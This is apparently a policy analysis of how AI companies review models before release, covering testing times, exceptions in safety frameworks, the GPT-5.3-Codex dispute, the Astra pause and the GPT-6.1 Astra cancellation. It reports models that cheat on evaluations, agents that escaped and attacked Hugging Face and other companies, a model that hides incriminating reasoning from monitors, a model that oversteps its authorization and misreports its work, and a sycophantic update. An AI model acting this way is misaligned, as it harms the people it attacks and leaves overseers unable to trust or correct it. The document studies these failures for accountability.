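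Two months later, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with much better access than it had for GPT-4.5. METR received the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. It still could not get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

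METR also warned readers against treating its work as formal oversight. OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said it has the final say over what its system cards contain. A tester who had too little time may therefore need the company's permission to say so in detail.

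### Can automation explain the shorter times?

The reported times don't form a clean series, because some cover the company's own tests and others cover one outsider's access.

| Model | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week of tests under the framework | Anonymous staff, confirmed by OpenAI's representative |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | One outside tester got a checkpoint a week before release | METR |
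| o3 (2025) | Days, for some staff and outside testers | Eight anonymous people, in the Financial Times |
| o3 (2025) | Two to three weeks, for the outsider with the longest access | OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute |

The six months spent on GPT-4 are probably a misleading baseline, since not all of that work was testing and much of it was new to everyone involved. But even the longest figure for o3 is less than the 20 business days that the European Commission's code treats as appropriate for most tests.

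Automation must explain some of the drop in testing time, but it doesn't explain the one week of testing for GPT-4o, which relied on human evaluators. An OpenAI representative said that week was "not the best way to do it". Automation also can't explain why OpenAI reportedly did not fine-tune its newer models, since this left out a test rather than speeding it up. OpenAI's automation doesn't help an outside group like METR unless the group's own tests are just as quick.

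The GPT-5.6 Sol results suggest another limit. METR estimates the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. A program that only checks whether the final answer is right would have produced the larger number. To detect the cheating, somebody has to work out how the model got its answers, which takes longer when the model tries to hide it.

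Heidecke's claim of a good balance is plausible for routine tests, but it is unsupported for difficult ones unless OpenAI publishes a comparison of its quick and slow tests.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet proved them in court.

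The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It says OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments, missed or ignored for weeks signs that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. The state also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The alleged targets of other attacks include foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own systems.

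ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), an early report, included no response from the company. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". According to the state, OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. These statements don't directly address the allegation about internal policies.

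If the allegations are true, this is the most harmful case in the series, but unlike in the others, the agents did their damage before the models' release. Testing a model without its safeguards is normal, but it is safe only if the model can't escape the test environment. A longer review in an environment that the models could escape could have done more harm.

The complaint also complicates METR's positive assessment of OpenAI's monitoring of internal use. In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, METR called the monitoring a reassuring sign because it had exposed incidents of misbehaviour. METR added that the usual pre-release tests cannot show whether models are learning to evade that monitoring.

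### What pressure and selective leaks explain

The link to commercial pressure is clearest for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date before they had the test results. For o3, anonymous sources said the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Microsoft had an obvious motive to improve Bing, but that doesn't establish why its managers skipped the board. The three enhancements and Murati's testimony concern an executive who allegedly misstated what others had decided. He may have been in a hurry, but the published accounts contain little evidence of it. California alleges a culture of growth over safety but has not yet proved it.

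There are also fewer independent sources than the amount of coverage suggests. Many outlets repeated the Financial Times story without adding witnesses. Fortune (2025) noted that The OpenAI Files, a large collection of criticism from June 2025, mostly gathered material the press had already published. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that much of the documentary evidence about Altman comes from memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded competing companies. thezvi found The New Yorker's article mostly fair but thought it tended to make things look suspicious.

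Even honest insiders may see only part of the process. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Such a person could easily miss a violation or report one that didn't happen.

Leaks also reveal little about how often companies hurry reviews. Suppose one company releases 40 models and hurries four of the reviews, and all four cases leak. Another hurries 20 reviews, and four of those cases leak. The public hears of four cases at each company. When a company lets a review stand, as OpenAI did when it paused Astra, nobody has a grievance to take to a reporter.

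The focus on OpenAI is probably the biggest distortion in the comparison between companies. Even the arguments about GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which concern what a company's rules cover, are about OpenAI. It has had a famous boardroom fight, a lawsuit that put its executives under oath, and many former safety staff who are willing to talk. It also hires outside testers, who can complain if they get too little time. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of its model, so no outside tester could report being rushed.

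## Exceptions written into AI companies' safety rules

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they decide what the exceptions are. If a rule gets in the way of a launch, a company can revise it openly, reinterpret it or break it. Outsiders can compare a revised rule with the old version. A reinterpretation leaves the wording unchanged, so outsiders notice only if the company explains its new reading or somebody checks the launch against the text. If the company breaks the rule, there may be no public record of it.

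### What the clauses allow

The table lists the main exceptions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and, in the last row, its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026).

| Exception | Who decides | What they must show | Public notice | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards after a rival's risky release | Chief executive or delegate, usually after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The release happened, overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's | Required | None stated |
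| A decision without the advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Nothing stated | None stated | None stated |
| Leaving a doubtful model outside the framework | Safety Advisory Group | No plausible chance of a danger that earlier safeguards do not cover | None stated | None stated |
| No extra safeguards for an adapted version of a model rated below High | Not stated | No reason to think its abilities have grown significantly | None stated | None stated |
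| No update to a model's risk report at the six-month check | OpenAI | Unchanged abilities, a stronger model due within a month, or a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference | None stated | The next check |

Only the first exception requires a public announcement, so outsiders could reliably count only its uses. The last exception could favour a company that releases models quickly, because OpenAI can keep skipping the scheduled update if a stronger model is always a few weeks away. However, OpenAI has promised a separate update if new evidence undermines its case that a model's risks are acceptable.

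The clause about rivals, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, applies when another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" this before lowering its own requirements in that area of risk. A sensible argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's unprotected model, refusing the same help protects few people and mostly inconveniences honest users.

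Fortune quoted one critic, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI had named the same danger as its reason for promising to stay more protective than the rival. But that promise requires safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, and OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk has risen. If five companies with the same clause each in turn add 2% to the overall risk, and each considers its own increase too small to matter, together they raise the risk by about 10%.

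Other companies' rules are similarly flexible. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This clause is looser than OpenAI's because it has no comparable conditions. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely make a catastrophic scenario possible. If a rival had already released a comparable model, Meta's model could therefore receive a lower rating without anyone invoking an exception.

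### How Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic started with a stricter promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time.

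Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the policy's third level of protections. The new version no longer required security at that level to withstand employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic loosened the requirement just before it first applied, when a company has the most to gain from doing so, though it made the change publicly and such insiders are very hard to stop.

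A policy revision close to a model release is weak evidence that the company changed its rules to suit the model. Anthropic's website lists four new versions of its safety policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July. With so many revisions and releases, some will fall close together by chance. Stronger evidence would be an edit that removed a requirement the next model would have failed.

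The largest revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some protections into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for guarding models against theft. In return, Anthropic added Risk Reports, which assess overall risk more broadly than a system card does, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the text of version 3.0, also describes how outsiders will review the Risk Reports.

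Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. An executive also cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that falling behind less careful companies would be bad for safety. TIME also reported that the new policy still commits Anthropic to a delay, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The commitment would therefore not apply if they believed a competitor was ahead.

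The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. He treated this as a question of whether people can trust the company's promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

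The insider has the better case on the wording, since Anthropic changed the rule in public and had reserved the right to do so. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The revision removed a limit that would have mattered only later, when keeping to it might have been very expensive. But thezvi's worry is reasonable. A company that revises a rule whenever it becomes expensive to follow never needs a waiver, so counting waivers would miss this kind of loosening.

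In August 2026, under its new approach, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report gives outsiders more to examine than the old policy did, but it does not set a fixed point at which Anthropic has to stop.

### Three releases and their labels

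A company can also keep its rules unchanged but say that they do not fully cover a release. In April 2025, within days of revising its framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told reporters that it was not a frontier model. The framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to Fortune that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

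OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 posed little new risk. The company released o3, a stronger reasoning model, in the same week and published a system card for it. But outsiders would have needed a similar document for GPT-4.1 to check that claim.

Google used a different label, "experimental", when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Within days it made the model free for anyone to use. It published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Google said it had tested the model's safety beforehand. Calling a release experimental is a poor reason to delay its documentation when the whole public has access, though it is a good one when access is limited to a few hundred testers.

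The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best documented of the three because OpenAI described its own mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI regularly adjusts ChatGPT's models through what it calls mainline updates. This one combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

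The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The review before launch had included automated tests, safety checks, conversations with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results were generally good and the trial users liked the model, but some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems. The company also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. OpenAI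 launched the model because of the good results, despite the experts' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

This is weaker evidence for exemption by classification than it first appears, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and treating the update as a major new model would not have supplied one. The label did affect what the public learned, since OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and so did not announce it in advance or give enough detail in the release notes. Afterwards OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was an expert's judgement, which would make its review stricter than before if it keeps the promise.

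In all three cases, the label clearly reduced or delayed what the company published. There is no good evidence that it led the company to skip tests for dangerous abilities. No known harm followed from GPT-4.1's missing report or Gemini's late one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The clearest example of a rule reinterpreted at launch is GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

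OpenAI based the High rating on three kinds of test. The model matched its predecessor on hacking puzzles and scored 90% on attacks against vulnerable web applications, up from 87%. It also completed 80% of a set of multi-step attacks on simulated networks, up from 53%. OpenAI considers good scores on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the rating anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

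Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers protections that include security controls, safeguards against misuse before an outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for about five months, but only by examining activity after the fact. It admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.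 It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough of that ability.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing and governance process, and that proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

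The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears beside the disputed requirement. But the phrase is part of the description of the danger, and the list of required safeguards has no such condition. In April 2025, ten months before the disputed launch, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

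An appendix to the framework also fits the critics' reading. It lists ways for OpenAI to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI can therefore rely on a model's lack of autonomy, but it has to demonstrate it.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. Other results in the model's system card were mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the problems in one set of multi-stage attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model was still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored the model's ability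 to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains weaken any safety argument based mainly on what a model cannot do.

OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not firmly rule that out either. The second assumption applied a lower standard of evidence to this one safeguard. A single case cannot show that the standard has fallen permanently, and no known harm came from using the model inside the company.

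### What California's law makes binding

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, gives the dispute legal weight. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also bars them from making misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. Each company decides most of what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this discretion made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing".

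SB 53 forbids a company from breaching its framework, but it also lets the company change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI would probably have complied if it had added the autonomy condition the day before the launch. Instead, it left the framework unchanged and explained its interpretation in the system card, so a court would have to decide what the original wording required.

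The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. For the firm in the earlier example, which loses $50 million for each week of delay, a one-week delay would cost as much as fifty maximum fines. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fines.

In February 2026 the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint is known. In May, OpenAI changed its designated framework under SB 53 to the Frontier Governance Framework. This document has a cybersecurity level worded much like the old High level, but it does not specifically require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" measures and covers internal use only "in some cases".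 A future complaint like the Midas Project's would therefore have to rely on vaguer text, although the ban on misleading statements might still cover what OpenAI says about the Preparedness Framework.

Two months later, the danger the disputed safeguard was meant to address became real in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model, so the breach does not settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

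OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and described rules it had already tightened. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires OpenAI to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each fragment of text it produces. If an alert suggests the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

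This rule depends on a model's capability and does not require a separate finding of long-range autonomy. In that respect, OpenAI's new practice is closer to its critics' reading of the old framework than to the company's own reading. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the safeguards for internal deployment.

### Rules that companies may have broken

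Clear breaches rarely become public, because the company has to admit them or an outsider has to prove them. Anthropic admitted some in October 2024, when it published a revised policy that also fixed the procedural gaps, as AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* mentions. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. It also found that standard techniques might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk.

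The three-day delay was trivial. The evaluations that may have understated a model's abilities were potentially more serious, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Still, Anthropic found these lapses by comparing its conduct with its own written rules and then published them, which few companies have done.

OpenAI may have broken a much more important rule. At the Critical level, its framework tells it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) raised the question of whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached that level. A model qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. The attack might meet that description, depending on how original it was and how well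 Hugging Face had defended itself.

OpenAI had not rated those models Critical, a level it first gave to Astra in September, so by its own rating it had no duty to halt in July. The rule applies only after the company assigns that rating, so a company that is slow to recognise a danger can carry on without formally breaking the rule. California's lawsuit over the attack may lead a court to examine what OpenAI knew and when.

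OpenAI also missed a step it had set for itself. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced the rewrite in August 2026, it already had a model that might have reached that level. The delay did not break a rule, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update and had set no date for it.

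## AI releases delayed or cancelled on safety grounds

In 2026, OpenAI delayed one flagship model and cancelled the next, and Anthropic withheld the full version of its strongest model from the public. These cases suggest that safety review does not always weaken and can still hold back a launch. The companies gave up more in some cases than in others, and each decision may have had reasons other than safety rules.

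### The pause before Astra

OpenAI began restricting its research before the tests that caused alarm about Astra. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

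On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and added restrictions on the model. The table shows what stopped and what continued.

| Date in 2026 | Stopped or held back | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research runs with code or internet tools; reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Limited code execution, after a short gap |
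| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run; many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs; some Astra training and tests |
| 28 August | Some small experimental runs | The large training run |
| 3 September | Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, except for a few testers | Release of Astra |

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. It also never said when Astra would otherwise have come out, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

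### Did OpenAI halt development as its framework requires?

OpenAI halted only part of the work, although its rule for the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development even for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical. The fact that OpenAI did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September would therefore be a weak defence.

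A better defence is that the rule requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards, not to finish installing them. The company listed its new controls the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, so on this reading the halt could end almost as soon as it began. This reading fits the wording, but it makes the rule very easy to satisfy, because a company could write such a list in an afternoon and resume training the next morning.

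The framework's more useful requirement is that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI came close to meeting it by pausing each piece of work until that work met the new controls. This may even have been safer than a total halt, since OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research into the secure environments first. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the framework's purpose more closely than its wording, "halt further development". But in its August posts, OpenAI described kinds of control, such as isolated test environments and encryption, without saying how strong each had to be, so outsiders had no published standard to check the work against.

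OpenAI itself judged the new safeguards sufficient. It had said it would test Astra's abilities with government agencies and outside safety organisations, but the framework gives outsiders no vote on a release.

OpenAI did publish evidence for its judgement. It found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals, before any other filters. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

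These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests. Six days after the launch, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough, but admitted in its safety overview that one of them, monitoring, was harder with Astra than with Sol because Astra was less likely to write incriminating thoughts into its visible reasoning.

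### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was meant to power ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and to do harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release.

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in tests and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users about its work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it went beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults are worse together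 because a user can correct an agent that oversteps and admits it, but may never find out if the agent misreports what it did.

Neither fault is among the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks. But after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and the cancellation is the clearest sign so far that it meant it. Its standard for model behaviour at launch seems to have risen.

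OpenAI has published no estimate of what the cancellation cost. The news came at an awkward time, one day before the company's annual developer conference, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But OpenAI already had other new models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). It therefore gave up only the improvement over a model less than four weeks old. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

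Altman described the decision as routine. He said that OpenAI often builds a model, finds that it falls short, improves it and releases it later, according to 杨's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标*. If so, this decision is less remarkable, and the public record understates how often review delays a release, because most such decisions never become news.

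Outside researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not want to rely on similar decisions in future. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments.

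Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failures. This warning applies to GPT-6.2, whose release seven weeks later is reassuring only if the model also behaves well on tests that were not used to train it.

### Mythos and releases to chosen customers

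Anthropic kept the full version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, from the public instead of cancelling it, and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic divided access the same way in September, when it gave Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it had picked, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

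OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

There is a good safety argument for a limited release. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and limiting access gives the first group a head start. OpenAI's framework accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard against malicious users, so a restricted release can be part of the normal process. Restricting access does much less to protect against a misaligned model, which could exceed its authority just as easily when the user is a trusted bank as when the user is a stranger.

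A restricted release is also weaker evidence of restraint than a cancelled one, because the company can still earn money from the model. Even without safety concerns, it might limit access if it were short of computing power, or if large customers would pay more for something their competitors couldn't get. As safeguards improve, a company worried about misuse should widen access, while one that profits from scarcity has a reason not to. Anthropic's safer public version and OpenAI's plan to extend Astra's hacking abilities to more defenders both fit the safety motive, though both also make commercial sense.

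### Models at work before release

A release review doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, starts using it on its own code in February, and begins a twenty-day release review in June. Rejecting the model would protect customers, but by then it will have been working inside the company's systems for four months, and the company may keep using it there.

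This gap is growing more important because the strongest models are now internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Some feared executives would put profit before safety.

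The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these fears are. But the models are clearly powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. If a company can get results like that from a model it never sells, it gives up less by not releasing it, so holding a model back will be weaker evidence of restraint than when companies could profit from models only by selling them.

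Internal models have also run with fewer protections than public ones. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He inferred from the incidents that published evaluations may not reflect how companies use their models.

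In this case, OpenAI has extended its safety review. The Astra system card describes alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff can use it widely for programming. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1, goes further and argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the review earlier, into training, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

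Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither reply gives outsiders a way to check what happens before release. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case OpenAI went beyond withholding a model from customers and deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack.

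### Why the companies held back

OpenAI's rules explain fairly well how it treated Astra from 7 August. The company had defined the Critical level long before, invoked it within a day of reaching its conclusion, and then accepted real delays. Axios reported that OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold even after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down. A company that cared only about beating its competitors would probably have carried on.

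But the rules don't explain the earlier two-week halt, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI wrote in its own posts that the attack was one of two reasons for slowing down and that the halt was meant to secure the training systems afterwards. Gioino reports that the GPT-6.1 decision also came days after OpenAI had disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months.

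Caution that follows an accident may not last. NASA fixed the failed joint after Challenger, yet it still had thousands of open waivers when it lost Columbia. OpenAI's new tests for internal use are only a few months old. They will be better evidence of a lasting change if they still block models after a long period without an accident.

Government pressure probably mattered less, though it was growing. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill from July would require companies to be able to shut down their models. In the week of the Astra warning, the Trump administration briefed selected companies on its plans to evaluate models before release. But a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay, and there is no public sign of an order. California did not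 sue until November, so its complaint can't have caused the earlier decisions, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

Commercial interest is harder to separate from safety. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, which gave them reason both to avoid another scandal and to keep growing, though Altman said after the cancellation that he had no timeline for an offering. The faults in GPT-6.1 would also have driven customers away, because few businesses want an agent that takes unauthorised actions and then misreports them. Review faces a harder test when a model works very well for its users but endangers everyone else. Astra was closer to that case, and OpenAI released it within four weeks of the first warning, with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

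## Waivers and early review in government AI policy

Governments also write exceptions into their AI rules, and most of these let a system go ahead with less checking. In June 2026, however, the US government used an exceptional power to force two Anthropic models off the market and get OpenAI to hold back a third model, within weeks of an order that had provided only for voluntary review.

### The 30-day window

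The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models that do well on it. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

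A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help officials choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so they can protect critical infrastructure.

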